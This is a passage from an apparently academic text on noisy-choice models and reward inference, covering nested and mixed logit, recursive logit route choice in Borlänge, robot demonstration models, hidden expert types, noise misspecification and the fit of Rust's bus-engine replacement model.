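The logit rule implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so with the action values fixed, adding an option leaves the odds between the old ones unchanged. The second cup of coffee was one case where this causes problems. The standard example is a commuter who drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour. Under the logit rule, the car and the red bus must remain equally likely, and the blue bus must be as likely as the red one, so each gets a probability of one third. The model therefore predicts that adding the blue bus will cut driving by a third. More plausibly, the commuter still drives half the time and splits the other half between the buses. Gérard Debreu pointed out the problem in 1960, a year after Luce published his axiom.

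The same thing happens when the analyst lists replacement in bay 1 and in bay 2 as separate actions. The owner replaces a worn engine with probability 0.475, so the odds of replacing are about 0.90 to 1. Listing the bays separately doubles these odds and raises the probability to 0.64, if we hold future values fixed. If the owner also expects both options in every later period, the soft Bellman equation gives 0.59, because a worn engine then lowers future value by less.

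Under hidden payoffs, the second listing gives the owner another independent shock, and the better of two shocks is on average 0.69σ higher than a single one. This is correct if the shock is specific to each bay, such as whether a mechanic is free, but wrong if it is a rattle in the engine, which is the same whichever bay he uses. In that case, an analyst who lists both bays but sees the owner replace engines as often as before will infer a replacement cost of 2.69 instead of 2.

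The entropy model has the same fault. An owner who chooses between the bays by tossing a coin adds log 2, or 0.69, to the entropy of his choices whenever he replaces an engine, and the model counts this increase as extra reward.

### Letting similar options share a shock

One remedy is the nested logit, which puts similar actions in a group, or nest. Each action's shock has a part that it shares with the rest of its nest and a part of its own. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the scale of the separate part to λσ, and the correlation between two shocks in the same nest is 1 − λ². The value of a nest is

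I(nest) = λσ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/(λσ))

where the sum runs over the actions in it. The expert chooses a nest by the logit rule with scale σ, using I(nest) as its value, and then an action within the nest by the logit rule with scale λσ.

When a nest contains two identical bays, I(nest) exceeds the value of a single bay by λσ log 2. At λ = 1 the shocks are independent and the probability of replacement is 0.64, as before. It falls to 0.56 at λ = 0.5 and approaches the original 0.475 as λ approaches 0.

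McFadden generalised this in 1978. In the derivation of the logit rule, the largest total payoff depended on W, the sum of the weights w(a) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ). McFadden replaced the sum with a function G of the weights. Doubling every weight must double G, and some further conditions ensure that G corresponds to a genuine probability distribution. The largest total is then still a Gumbel, and

V(s) = σ log G

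π(a|s) = w(a) × (derivative of G with respect to w(a)) / G

Setting G = W gives the ordinary logit. For the nested logit, G is the sum of (Σ w(a)^(1/λ))^λ over all nests, where the inner sum covers the actions in each nest. Other choices of G allow an action to belong to several nests at once. Models built this way are called generalised extreme-value models. Each shock on its own still has a Gumbel distribution, so these models relax the assumption that shocks are independent but not the assumption about their shape.

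The entropy model has a matching repair, which replaces the bonus of σ times the entropy of all the actions with λσ times that entropy plus (1 − λ)σ times the entropy of the choice between nests. Maximising reward plus this new bonus gives exactly the nested logit. As λ approaches 0, the bonus for randomising between the two bays disappears. A default-weighted logit also works if the two bays split the default probability that a single replacement action would have.

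The mixed logit takes a different route and averages ordinary logits over rewards that vary:

π(a|s) = ∫ f(θ) [exp(Q_θ(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q_θ(s,b)/σ)] dθ

Here f(θ) is the distribution of the reward parameters θ. Suppose half of all commuters drive 90% of the time and the other half drive 10% of the time, with the red bus as the only alternative. Adding the blue bus lowers these figures to 82% and 5%, so average driving falls from 50% to 44%. It would fall to 33% if the group as a whole obeyed the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Each commuter does obey it, but the group does not, because the blue bus mostly attracts people who were already taking the red one. McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model arbitrarily closely. The integral seldom has an exact formula, so the analyst has to average over many simulated values of θ.

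With all three remedies, the modeller must still decide which options are alike, or at least which features could make them alike. Route choice is a good place to test the remedies because road maps provide some of this information.

### Choosing a road through a network

Many routes between two places share most of their length, and a town has far too many routes to list. Older models used a sample of routes, and their estimates could change when the analyst added or removed a few. *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set* (Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom, 2013) avoids listing routes by using a dynamic model called the recursive logit. At each junction the driver chooses only the next road, taking into account the value of the rest of the trip.

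The model is Rust's with certain outcomes and no discounting, and these two features make it easy to solve. Let v(a|k) be the reward, normally negative, for taking road a after road k, and let z(k) = exp(V(k)/σ). The soft Bellman equation becomes

z(k) = Σ exp(v(a|k)/σ) z(a)

with z = 1 at the destination. These equations are linear, so a computer can solve them quickly even for thousands of roads. A solution may not exist, however, because there is no discount factor below 1 to guarantee one. The roads have to be costly enough, relative to the number of routes, for the sums to stay finite.

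Multiplying the choice probabilities along a route cancels the values of all the roads in between, which leaves a probability proportional to exp(total reward/σ). The recursive logit is therefore an ordinary logit over every possible route, including the infinitely many that go round in circles. Ziebart and colleagues' path model has the same formula when outcomes are certain, so both models have the ordinary logit's bus problem. If a driver can go left, or go right and choose between two roads just before the destination, and all three routes are equally long, both models give each route a probability of one third, although we would expect about half the drivers to go left.

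Mai, Frejinger and Fosgerau (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, let the noise scale vary from road to road:

V(k) = σ(k) log Σ exp([v(a|k) + V(a)]/σ(k))

In the example with three routes, suppose the scale is 1 at the start and σ′ at the late fork on the right. The probability of going left is then 1/(1 + 2^σ′), which is 0.41 when σ′ is 0.5 and approaches one half as σ′ approaches 0. The values along a route no longer cancel, so the odds between two routes depend on the rest of the network. In a larger example with two groups of three routes, Mai and colleagues close the most popular route. The other two routes in its group become 151% more likely, while those in the other group become 93% more likely. Under the ordinary logit, all five would become more likely by the same percentage.

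The extra flexibility makes the equations nonlinear, and the analyst must solve them again for every guess at the parameters. Mai and colleagues start from the solution of the linear model, which cuts the iterations from about 200 to 100, and accept rough solutions until the search is close to the best parameters.

They tested the model on 1,832 car trips in Borlänge, a Swedish town whose network has 3,077 junctions and 7,459 road links. Congestion was low enough to treat travel times as fixed. They could not estimate a separate scale for each of the thousands of links, so they made the scale a function of three features of each link, including the number of exits at its end. The model fitted the trips significantly better than the recursive logit. It also predicted better in a test that they repeated 40 times, estimating both models on a random 80% of the trips and testing them on the remaining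 20%.

Fosgerau and colleagues had added a simpler correction for overlapping routes, called link size, which adjusts the reward of a link according to the traffic expected on it. In Mai and colleagues' tests, both models predicted better with link size than either did without it, and the nested model with link size predicted best. But link size does not remove the independence of irrelevant alternatives unless the analyst recalculates it whenever the network changes. Otherwise, when a road closes, its traffic still spreads over the remaining routes in fixed proportions. The nested model is therefore more valuable for counterfactuals than its advantage in predicting existing trips suggests.

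Frejinger and Bierlaire (2006) also used a mixed logit to model route choice in Borlänge, giving routes a shared random component if they used the same major roads. It fitted GPS data significantly better than an ordinary logit, with or without a correction for overlap. *Recursive Network MEV Model for Route Choice Analysis* (Mai, 2015) introduced generalised extreme-value shocks into the recursive model, so that the shocks to roads leaving the same junction can be correlated too.

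### Robots and nearly identical movements

A person guiding a robot arm has a continuum of possible movements, nearly all of which have close neighbours. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that the logit rule, which roboticists usually call the Boltzmann model, was never designed for this. A movement with many near-copies shares its probability with all of them, while one squeezed between two obstacles has few competitors. Their alternative divides the weight of each movement by the amount of similar movement available:

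p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / ∫ similarity(ξ,ξ′) dξ′

Here ξ is a movement and R(ξ) is its total reward. Similarity is highest when two movements have the same features, such as distance from the table, and falls along a bell curve as their features diverge. If several movements have identical features and no others are similar, together they get the probability that a single movement with those features would have.

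Bobu and colleagues tested the formula with 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. In the control group, 40 people chose between equally long paths to the left and right of an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 had two additional paths on the right. The Boltzmann model predicts that 23% of this group would go left, and LESS predicts 47.5%. In the experiment 41% did, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

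The direction of this result is convincing, but the samples are small. The test also treats the control group's 47.5% as exact. If the true share were 60%, which is possible with only 40 people, the Boltzmann prediction would rise to 33%, and the observed 41% would no longer be clearly above it. People in the second group also tended to prefer one of the three paths on the right, which neither model predicts.

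When used to infer rewards, LESS and the Boltzmann model differ mainly in how much a robot learns from each demonstration. The Boltzmann model treats a demonstration as weak evidence if there are many similar movements, because those would have earned nearly as much, and as strong evidence if there are few. In simulations with eight different rewards, each model inferred the reward better when the simulated person followed that model, so LESS helps only if people do group similar movements.

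Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. Since nobody can list every possible movement, they compared each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives and checked whether a new sample changed the inferred reward. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model with samples of up to 100 movements, and the two were equally consistent with 300 or more. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, LESS was less consistent. They suggest that a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominate the Boltzmann estimate and keep it stable. They could not check which model was more accurate, because the participants' true rewards were unknown.

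Pooling also assumes that all 12 people wanted the same thing. If they did not, their differences become part of the noise.

### When lasting differences look like noise or habit

In the engine example, suppose half the owners pay 1 for a replacement and the other half pay 3. All of them have the usual running costs, discount factor and noise, and they draw fresh shocks every period.

| Owners | Good engines replaced | Worn engines replaced | Share of periods with a worn engine |
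|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement costs 1 | 33.2% | 64.5% | 34% |
| Replacement costs 3 | 8.2% | 30.6% | 60% |
| Both groups pooled | 23.8% | 42.9% | 47% |

An analyst who assumes that all the owners are alike will fit one reward to the last row and estimate that a replacement costs 1.43 and a period with a worn engine costs 0.61. The true averages are 2 and 1. Both estimates are too low relative to the noise, so the owners seem to care less about costs and to choose more erratically than any of them does. Part of the error arises because owners who avoid replacement have worn engines more often and so supply most of the data on those engines.

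Pooling the owners' decisions also creates the appearance of habit. An owner who replaced his last worn engine replaces the next one 49% of the time, compared with 38% for an owner who kept it. This difference arises because the previous decision indicates which kind of owner he is, not because it influences the next one. James Heckman called this spurious state dependence in 1981, and Rust suspected it in his data on the newer buses.

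Whether owners form real habits or simply have different costs matters for policy. A subsidy for one replacement could change what owners do for years if they form habits, but if they only differ in costs, its effect on their decisions ends once the subsidised engine has worn out. The analyst needs several decisions by each owner to distinguish these cases. Once she knows an owner's type, his last decision should improve her forecast only if he has a habit. Even then, a shopper who tends to buy the same brand again through inattention would look much like one with a habit.

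### Sorting experts into types

Economists usually handle lasting differences by assuming a small number of types, each with its own reward. If a share q(k) of experts belongs to type k, the probability of one expert's recorded choices is

Σ q(k) × product over t of π_k(a_t|s_t)

This is a mixed logit in which θ stays the same for an expert's whole history. The analyst does not observe anyone's type, so she uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

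1. Given the current guess at the rewards and shares, compute the probability that each expert belongs to each type.
2. Using those probabilities as weights, estimate each type's reward again by maximum likelihood, and set each type's share to its average weight.

Suppose the analyst currently has the two types in the table, with equal shares. An owner who has replaced eight of ten worn engines has a 99% probability of being the cheaper type, so his choices count almost entirely towards the estimate of that type's reward. An owner who has replaced five of ten has a 59% probability, so his choices count towards both estimates. If the analyst saw only one decision per owner, no probability would be far from one half, and the data could hardly separate the types. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure can stop at a local maximum, so analysts usually run it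 from several starting points.

Solving the soft Bellman equation for every type in every round is slow. Peter Arcidiacono and Robert Miller showed in 2011 how to use Hotz and Miller's shortcut instead. The shortcut requires each type's choice frequencies, which the analyst cannot observe but can estimate using the weights from the first step. Arcidiacono and Miller also allowed an expert's type to change over time. They showed that in many problems the analyst needs the choice probabilities for only a few periods ahead. This is true of engine replacement, for example, because replacing an engine gives the same fresh start whatever state the old one was in.

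In the same year, the machine learning researchers Monica Babeș-Vroman and colleagues introduced a similar method, which uses expectation-maximisation to group demonstrations by intention and infer a reward for each group. Without the groups, a robot that watches some drivers who want to arrive quickly and others who want a smooth ride will learn a compromise that suits neither. The analyst has to choose the number of groups in this method, but a Bayesian method that Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim proposed in 2012 infers it from the data.

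Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang inferred the rewards of people who read fiction in instalments, using the text of each chapter as part of the state and allowing for hidden differences between readers. Free access helped readers with a high willingness to pay get through weaker episodes, which could increase their later purchases. This finding favours charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free. A model of one average reader could not have identified which readers respond this way.

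Hidden types multiply the computation, so faster methods matter more. Khwaja and Srivastava (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation*, estimate future values by simulating what an expert might do next. The older version of this method uses each simulated history to value only its starting state. Their version updates the value of every state in the history, and it was 6 to 14 times as fast with about 5.77 million states. They note that it also works with Arcidiacono and Miller's procedure.

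### Shocks that persist

Many hidden influences on payoffs, such as a shortage of rebuilt engines, last longer than the one-month shocks in Rust's model but not as long as the differences that types describe. Such a shock becomes part of the state, and the analyst has to infer it.

Persistent shocks make the model harder to solve and its likelihood harder to compute. A shock with ten possible levels turns Rust's 90 mileage intervals into 900 states, so each step of the fast method for solving the soft Bellman equation takes about 1,000 times as much computation. The likelihood is no longer a simple product over months, because last month's choice contains information about this month's shock. To compute it directly, the researcher would have to add up the probabilities of every possible sequence of shocks, and ten levels over 120 months give 10^120 sequences.

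She can avoid most of this work by moving through the log one month at a time and updating the probability of each level, which takes about 100 multiplications a month. Gregor Reich developed a recursive method of this kind for continuous shocks in 2018. Rawat and Rust consider recursive methods efficient but still burdensome for estimation. Two Bayesian methods from 2009, one by Andriy Norets and one by Susumu Imai, Neelam Jain and Andrew Ching, instead draw plausible values of the hidden shocks along with the unknown parameters, which also lets the analyst drop the Gumbel assumption.

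## What a wrong noise model does to the inferred rewards

The shocks may be correlated, and they may also not follow the Gumbel distribution that the analyst assumes. Alternatively, the expert may make mistakes that the analyst's model treats as responses to a hidden payoff. Either wrong assumption about the shocks' distribution or the expert's mistakes can distort the inferred reward, but some predictions remain correct.

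### A test that many shapes would pass

Larsen, Oswald and colleagues (2012) tested the Gumbel assumption in Rust's model of engine replacement and could not reject it in most specifications. This supports the assumption only weakly, because the analyst also estimates the costs, and a change in the estimated costs can hide an error in the shape of the noise distribution.

In the engine example, a wrong noise model can go undetected because different shocks and costs produce the same replacement rates. With Gumbel shocks and σ = 1, an owner with costs of 2 for replacing an engine and 1 for running a worn one replaces 17.5% of good engines and 47.5% of worn ones. Suppose instead that the shock to replacing, relative to keeping, is about 6.5 in 17.5% of periods and about −1.4 in the rest, with slight variation around each value. These shocks also average zero, and their upper half contributes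 as much to the average as it does with Gumbel shocks, which is one way of holding the spread fixed. An owner with these shocks and costs of about 9.5 for replacing an engine and 5.0 for running a worn one has the same replacement rates.

The Gumbel model is wrong but fits this owner's choice probabilities perfectly, so a test on his choices would reject it no more often than if it were true, however long the log. But if replacement cost 1 more, the owner would replace 8.2% of good engines and 30.6% of worn ones under Gumbel shocks, whereas under the other shocks he would replace no good engines and 17.5% of worn ones.

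### Costs that move and predictions that mostly stay

A wrong noise distribution is hard to detect from only two frequencies. It is easier to detect in Rust's model, which has 90 mileage intervals and running costs that rise linearly with mileage. Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, measured how much the cost parameters could still vary. They solved the model with Gumbel shocks and costs close to Rust's estimates for the 37 buses from 1975, but lowered the replacement cost by 5 and the discount factor slightly so that some engines would be replaced at low mileage. They then looked for every pair of cost parameters that could produce the same 90 replacement probabilities under some other distribution of shocks that averaged zero and were independent of mileage.

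This search is manageable because the choices depend on the distribution at only a limited number of points. At each mileage the owner replaces the engine if the shock to replacing, relative to keeping, exceeds a threshold. Only the positions of the 90 thresholds and the average shock between neighbouring thresholds matter. Each average must lie between its two thresholds, and a similar condition applies in each tail. For given choice probabilities all the conditions are linear, so a standard linear-programming routine can check whether a proposed pair of costs is possible.

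The possible costs included values five times those that generated the data, and values more than a thousand times too large when Norets and Tang dropped the straight-line assumption. The owner replaced the newest engines with a probability of around one in 10,000, and a shock that rare could be worth 10 or several thousand without changing how often he replaced them. On Rust's real data for the same 37 buses, the 90% confidence set for the costs was also far larger than Rust's standard errors suggest.

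Predictions of behaviour were much more stable. Norets and Tang changed the pattern of use, raising a bus's monthly chance of staying in the same mileage interval from 39% to 60% and its chance of moving up two intervals from about 1% to 10%. They held the costs and the distribution of shocks fixed and computed the range of possible replacement probabilities at each mileage. The ranges were narrow below interval 85 and much wider from there up. Requiring the distribution to stay close to the one implied by Gumbel shocks cut the range of possible costs sharply but barely changed most of the predictions.

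A likely reason is that most of the new thresholds fall between old ones, where the observed probabilities already restrict the distribution. In this experiment the new pattern raised the probability of replacement at every mileage, so at the highest mileages the prediction depends on a part of the distribution that the old choices did not cover. The two-state engine example has this problem almost everywhere. Before trusting a prediction from Rust's model, an analyst should check whether it requires choice probabilities outside the range in her data.

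### Estimating the shape as well

Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2016), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, explain why the shape of the noise distribution matters more in repeated decisions than in one-off ones. A flexible reward function may be able to compensate for a wrong distribution in a one-off choice. But when decisions repeat, the distribution also describes what the expert expects from future shocks, so an error in it distorts the value of every future state.

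The data can determine both the reward weights and the relevant part of the shock distribution if the observed state varies continuously. The choice probability then also varies continuously, and each of its values corresponds to one threshold of the shocks. The Bellman equation then gives a linear equation for the whole threshold function, which has a single solution for any given reward weights. The analyst still has to fix the location and scale of the shocks. At least one observed variable must also vary continuously when the others are held fixed, which excludes Rust's model, where the running cost depends on mileage alone. If the number of states is finite and the shocks can take any value, a range of rewards is always consistent with the data.

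In simulations with true weights of −1 and −2, Buchholz and colleagues' method gave average estimates of −1.02 and −1.95 from 1,000 observations, with standard deviations of 0.36 and 0.22. With 4,000 observations, the standard deviations fell to 0.23 and 0.12. But the simulated shocks were Gumbel, so these results show that the method works in a case where the ordinary logit would also have worked.

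Norets and Shimizu (2023), in *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, accept that the reward may be known only within a range and look for a practical way to compute that range. They model the shocks as a mixture of Gumbel distributions, each with its own centre and spread. The choice probabilities and the value of each state still have exact formulas, so solving the model takes about as much computation as with a single Gumbel. When there are finitely many states, a mixture can exactly reproduce the choice probabilities produced by any shock distribution with a positive density and a finite mean. Matching the bus model exactly could take 182 components, but a few are usually close enough.

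The 2022 version of the same paper tested the method on simulated data for 100 workers over eight periods. The workers can fall ill, and each period they decide whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. The shocks came from a mixture of two Gumbel distributions. The aim was to predict the average number of doctor visits if seeing a doctor became free.

| | True value | Ordinary logit, 95% interval | Flexible shocks, 95% interval for the possible range |
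|---|---|---|---|
| Visits at current prices | 1.49 | 1.15 to 1.55 | 0.99 to 1.84 |
| Visits if free | 2.31 | 1.46 to 1.94 | 1.10 to 3.99 |

The logit's interval for free visits misses the true value by a wide margin, while the flexible model's interval contains it. The flexible model's best estimate was hardly closer, at 1.72 compared with the logit's 1.70, but its interval was six times as wide and reflected the uncertainty better. These figures come from one simulated sample in which both methods also underestimated visits at current prices, so chance probably explains part of the miss.

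### Bounds around an assumed shape

An analyst who finds it too pessimistic to allow every noise distribution, but too trusting to allow only one, can use the method in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (Christensen and Connault, 2023). She starts with the Gumbel distribution and computes the smallest and largest predictions over all distributions within a chosen distance of it. In a 2019 version of the paper, Christensen and Connault note that the assumed shape affects a prediction twice, through the estimated reward and again when the analyst solves the model under the new conditions.

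A one-off version of the engine decision shows how the bounds work. Suppose the analyst knows the payoffs, the owner replaces 47.5% of worn engines, and the replacement price then rises by σ. With Gumbel shocks, the model predicts that he will replace 25.0%. The data identify the share of shocks large enough to justify replacement at the old price, but not how many of those are also large enough at the new one.

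We can measure the distance between two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log of the ratio of their densities. A normal distribution is about 0.01 away from the distribution that Gumbel shocks imply for the difference between the options, if both have the same variance. If we allow any distribution within that distance that matches the observed 47.5%, the predicted share ranges from 20.1% to 29.8%. Beyond a distance of about 0.35, the range stays at 0% to 47.5%, which is the range the observed frequency implies without any assumption about the distribution's shape. Further restrictions, such as a mean of zero, would narrow the ranges.

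The extreme distributions have a simple form, so the analyst doesn't have to search over infinitely many distributions. To reach 29.8%, she multiplies the assumed density by 1.19 for shocks that justify replacement at the new price and by 0.79 for those that justified it only at the old one. In general, she solves a small convex problem with one Lagrange multiplier for each restriction and one for the distance, as in the derivation of maximum entropy. She solves this problem again for different rewards, because the reward that fits the data changes with the distribution. Christensen and Connault add that large changes in the distribution can have asymmetric effects, which an analysis of very small changes would miss.

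### When the analyst assumes the wrong kind of expert

All these methods still assume that the expert responds optimally to hidden payoffs. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied what happens when the model of behaviour is wrong. They considered the three standard models in machine learning: perfect choice, Boltzmann mistakes (the logit rule with hard action values) and maximum causal entropy (the same rule with soft action values). They counted an error as harmless by a weaker standard if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and by a stricter one if it ranks all policies in the same order.

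By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model is safe exactly when the expert's most likely action in every state is optimal. The pattern of his errors doesn't otherwise matter. By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models tolerate only an error in the noise scale, which multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number. The model of perfect choice tolerates no misspecification by either standard.

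The engine's owner can violate even the weaker condition. In the table below, his true costs are 2 for replacing the engine and 1 for running a worn one, and his noise scale is 1. The analyst assumes the same form for the costs and fits the observed frequencies exactly.

| How the owner chooses | What the analyst assumes | Inferred cost of replacing | Inferred cost of running a worn engine | Best plan under the inferred costs |
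|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft values | Soft values | 2.00 | 1.00 | Replace worn engines |
| Soft values | Hard values | 2.20 | 0.80 | Never replace |
| Hard values | Soft values | 1.84 | 1.16 | Replace worn engines |
| Hard values | Hard values, σ = 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | Replace worn engines |

In the second row, each inferred cost is wrong by only 0.2, but this reverses the best plan. An owner with soft values keeps 52.5% of worn engines, although replacing them gives the lowest recorded costs, so his most likely action is not optimal in Skalse and Abate's sense. A machine that minimised the inferred costs would never replace an engine. Starting from a good engine, its true costs would be 8.18, compared with 6.21 for the best plan and 8.15 for the noisy owner it learned from. The opposite mistake, in the third row, distorts the costs by similar amounts but leaves the best plan unchanged.

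Skalse and Abate also found that the standard models are not robust to errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small. The cause is reward shaping, which under an assumed discount factor β′ adds β′E[h(s′)|s,a] − h(s) to the reward, where h can be any function. If the true factor is β, these terms don't fully cancel and leave (β′ − β)E[h(s′)|s,a]. Suppose β is 0.9, β′ is 0.89 and h is −1,000 for a worn engine and 0 for a good one. This leaves a bonus of 10 for any action certain to lead to a worn engine, which makes keeping worn engines look best.

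An analyst who fixes the reward of one action cannot choose such an extreme h. Suppose she knows that replacement costs 2 but wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.5. The running costs she infers are too high, but with the true discount factor it is still optimal under those costs to replace only worn engines. The theorem is therefore most worrying for methods that return an arbitrary one of the rewards that fit.

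### How small errors become large

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured the distance between the true and inferred rewards, which is more informative about a nearly correct model than classifying its errors as harmless or harmful. They concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. One source of error is an expert whose preference is weak relative to his noise. If he takes action A 51% of the time in a one-off choice between A and B, the logit rule with σ = 1 implies that A is worth 0.04 more than B. At 49%, it implies that A is worth 0.04 less. The two inferred rewards differ little relative to the noise, but a machine that maximises reward acts only on the sign of the difference, so it would choose A in the first case and B in the second.

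Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2023). They too constructed small biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they chose those biases to do as much damage as possible. Under further assumptions, they proved that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human, so a more accurate model gives a tighter bound. Their experiments on simulated and human behaviour supported the theory.

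The central assumption is that the log-likelihood curves strongly in the reward parameters, so that a reward far from the best-fitting one fits clearly worse. For a single choice between two actions under the logit rule with σ = 1, the curvature is π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when the actions are equally likely and only 0.001 when one has a probability of 0.1%. If the analyst's model gets a choice probability wrong by 0.1 percentage points, the inferred difference in value changes by 0.004 near even odds, but by 0.69 if the probability is 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The same low curvature allowed costs a thousand times too large in the bus model. Choices that an expert almost never makes are a poor basis for inferring a reward unless the analyst has good reason to trust her noise model in the tails.

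### Irrationality that helps

Modelling a systematically biased person as merely noisy can make the inferred reward worse than the analyst's guess before seeing any data. *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference* (Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, 2021) showed this for biases represented as changes to the Bellman equation. It also showed that a biased person's behaviour can carry more information about the reward than a rational person's if the analyst models the bias correctly.

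Short-sighted owners illustrate both findings. Suppose that replacing an engine costs 2, but the analyst does not know this. If an owner with perfect foresight replaces every worn engine and no good ones, she can infer only that a replacement costs between 0 and 2.64. A second owner has the same costs but considers only the current period and the next. He keeps his worn engines, which implies that a replacement costs more than 1.90. A third owner, also with the same costs, considers three periods and replaces his worn engines, which implies a cost below about 2.31. If the analyst knows how many periods each short-sighted owner considers, she can narrow the range to between 1.90 and 2.31, although neither owner ever chooses at random. If she wrongly assumes that the second owner has perfect foresight, she will conclude that a replacement costs more than 2.64.

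The analyst gets this benefit only if she learns the bias from something other than the choices she is interpreting. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an analyst cannot recover both an unrestricted bias and an unrestricted reward from the same behaviour.

### When more caution looks like less

Noise can also distort the inferred reward when the chooser has no bias and the analyst knows the noise exactly. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester, 2018) shows this for the common practice of adding random shocks to a model of risk preferences. In these models, the probability of choosing a gamble can fall and then rise again as risk aversion increases, although we would expect it only to fall. Two levels of risk aversion can therefore imply the same choice probability.

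Suppose a person chooses between a guaranteed $2 and a gamble that pays $1 or $5 with equal chance. Her utility from x dollars is (1 − exp(−ρx))/ρ, where a higher ρ means greater risk aversion. She follows the logit rule with σ = 0.05.

| Risk aversion ρ | Certain amount worth as much as the gamble | Probability of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2.13 | 72% |
| 0.7 | $1.91 | 38% |
| 1 | $1.68 | 26% |
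| 2 | $1.35 | 38% |
| 4 | $1.17 | 49% |

The gamble becomes steadily less attractive as ρ rises down the table. But a higher ρ also flattens her utility over these amounts, so the utility gap between the gamble and the certain $2 eventually shrinks while the noise stays the same size. A very risk-averse person then chooses almost at random. An analyst who sees the gamble chosen 38% of the time cannot tell whether ρ is 0.7 or 2. At this noise scale, no level of risk aversion can explain someone who takes the gamble only 10% of the time, so the analyst would have to conclude that her choices are less noisy.

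A well-chosen second question can separate the two candidates. If the certain amount falls to $1.50, the person with ρ = 0.7 takes the gamble 92% of the time and the one with ρ = 2 takes it 46%. Apesteguia and Ballester instead suggest a noise model in which risk aversion varies from choice to choice. The person would then take the original gamble whenever her current ρ is below about 0.61, so shifting the whole distribution of ρ upwards could never make her take it more often. They found the same anomaly in choices between earlier and later rewards, and recommend the same remedy.

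## How well the models fit and predict

An analyst can check a model of noisy choice by measuring how closely it fits the choices used to estimate it, how well it predicts new choices in the same setting, and how well it predicts choices after the setting changes.

An analyst can learn little about the noise from a close fit, because a flexible enough reward lets almost any noise model match the choice frequencies exactly. Predicting new choices from the same setting is a check for overfitting, but two models that imply the same frequencies will predict those choices equally well, even if they explain the noise differently. Predicting choices in a different setting is more informative, because the analyst has to keep the same reward and noise model and can no longer adjust one to make up for an error in the other.

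### Fitting Zurcher's decisions

Rust estimated his model on 104 of the Madison buses. Only 60 of the 8,156 monthly decisions in this sample were replacements, so a model that always predicted "keep" would have been right more than 99% of the time. He therefore judged fit by the log-likelihood, the log of the probability that a model assigns to all the recorded choices. Values closer to zero indicate a better fit.

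Zurcher replaced the engines of newer buses about 57,600 miles earlier on average than those of buses from 1975, even though a replacement cost about $9,500 for the newer buses and $7,500 for the older ones. In the fitted model, this is because monthly running costs rise faster with mileage for the newer buses, by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the engine, compared with $1.70 for the older ones. Rust had no records of running costs to check these figures against.

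The replacement price also gives the noise a dollar value. For the 1975 buses, σ is about $750. At a mileage where Zurcher replaces one engine in twenty each month, the shocks when he does replace one must favour replacement by about $3,000 on average, or 40% of the replacement cost. A serious component failure might favour replacement by that much, but a free service bay hardly could. The model's fit to the replacement dates does not show whether shocks of this size are realistic.

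Rust tested several shapes for the running costs against a model with a separate cost in each of the 90 mileage intervals, which fits as well as any cost function can. He could not reject any of them, but the test was easy to pass because the 1975 buses had only 33 replacements spread over all those intervals. For these buses, the straight-line model had a log-likelihood of −163.6 and the unrestricted model −138.6. A model in which the manager ignores mileage and replaces engines at random at a constant rate would have a log-likelihood of −193.5. By Rust's count of the restrictions, the test would narrowly fail to reject that model at the 5% level. It would reject the model if it left out the twelve or so intervals that no bus in the group had reached.

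Rust also tested whether Zurcher planned ahead by comparing a model with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 to a myopic one, in which Zurcher replaces an engine only when that month's running costs justify it. The table gives the log-likelihoods for all 104 buses.

| Shape of running costs | Plans ahead | Considers only this month |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −300.3 | −306.6 |
| Square root | −299.3 | −302.7 |
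| Quadratic | −297.9 | −299.3 |
| Cubic | −296.5 | −296.4 |
| Any shape | −261.6 | −261.6 |

If costs are assumed to be linear, a model in which Zurcher plans ahead fits better than one in which he considers only current costs. The significance level is 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the older ones, or about 0.004 for the two together if each group has its own costs. The advantage shrinks as the cost function becomes more flexible, and it disappears when the function can take any shape. The evidence that Zurcher planned ahead therefore depends on restricting the shape of the cost function. Rust also could not estimate how far ahead Zurcher looked, since a discount factor of 0.98 fitted almost as well as 0.999999.

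Rust's better argument against the myopic model came from asking Zurcher himself. For the 1975 buses, the myopic model implies that an engine with 300,000 miles costs about $4,200 a month more to run than a new one, while the forward-looking model implies about $100. At 450,000 miles, the myopic model predicts that Zurcher would replace more than 20% of engines each month, and the forward-looking model about 7%. Too few of his engines had passed 300,000 miles for the records to show which prediction was right, so Rust showed him the competing replacement curves and asked which best described what he did. Zurcher chose the ones that level off at 7% or 8%, and added that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage.

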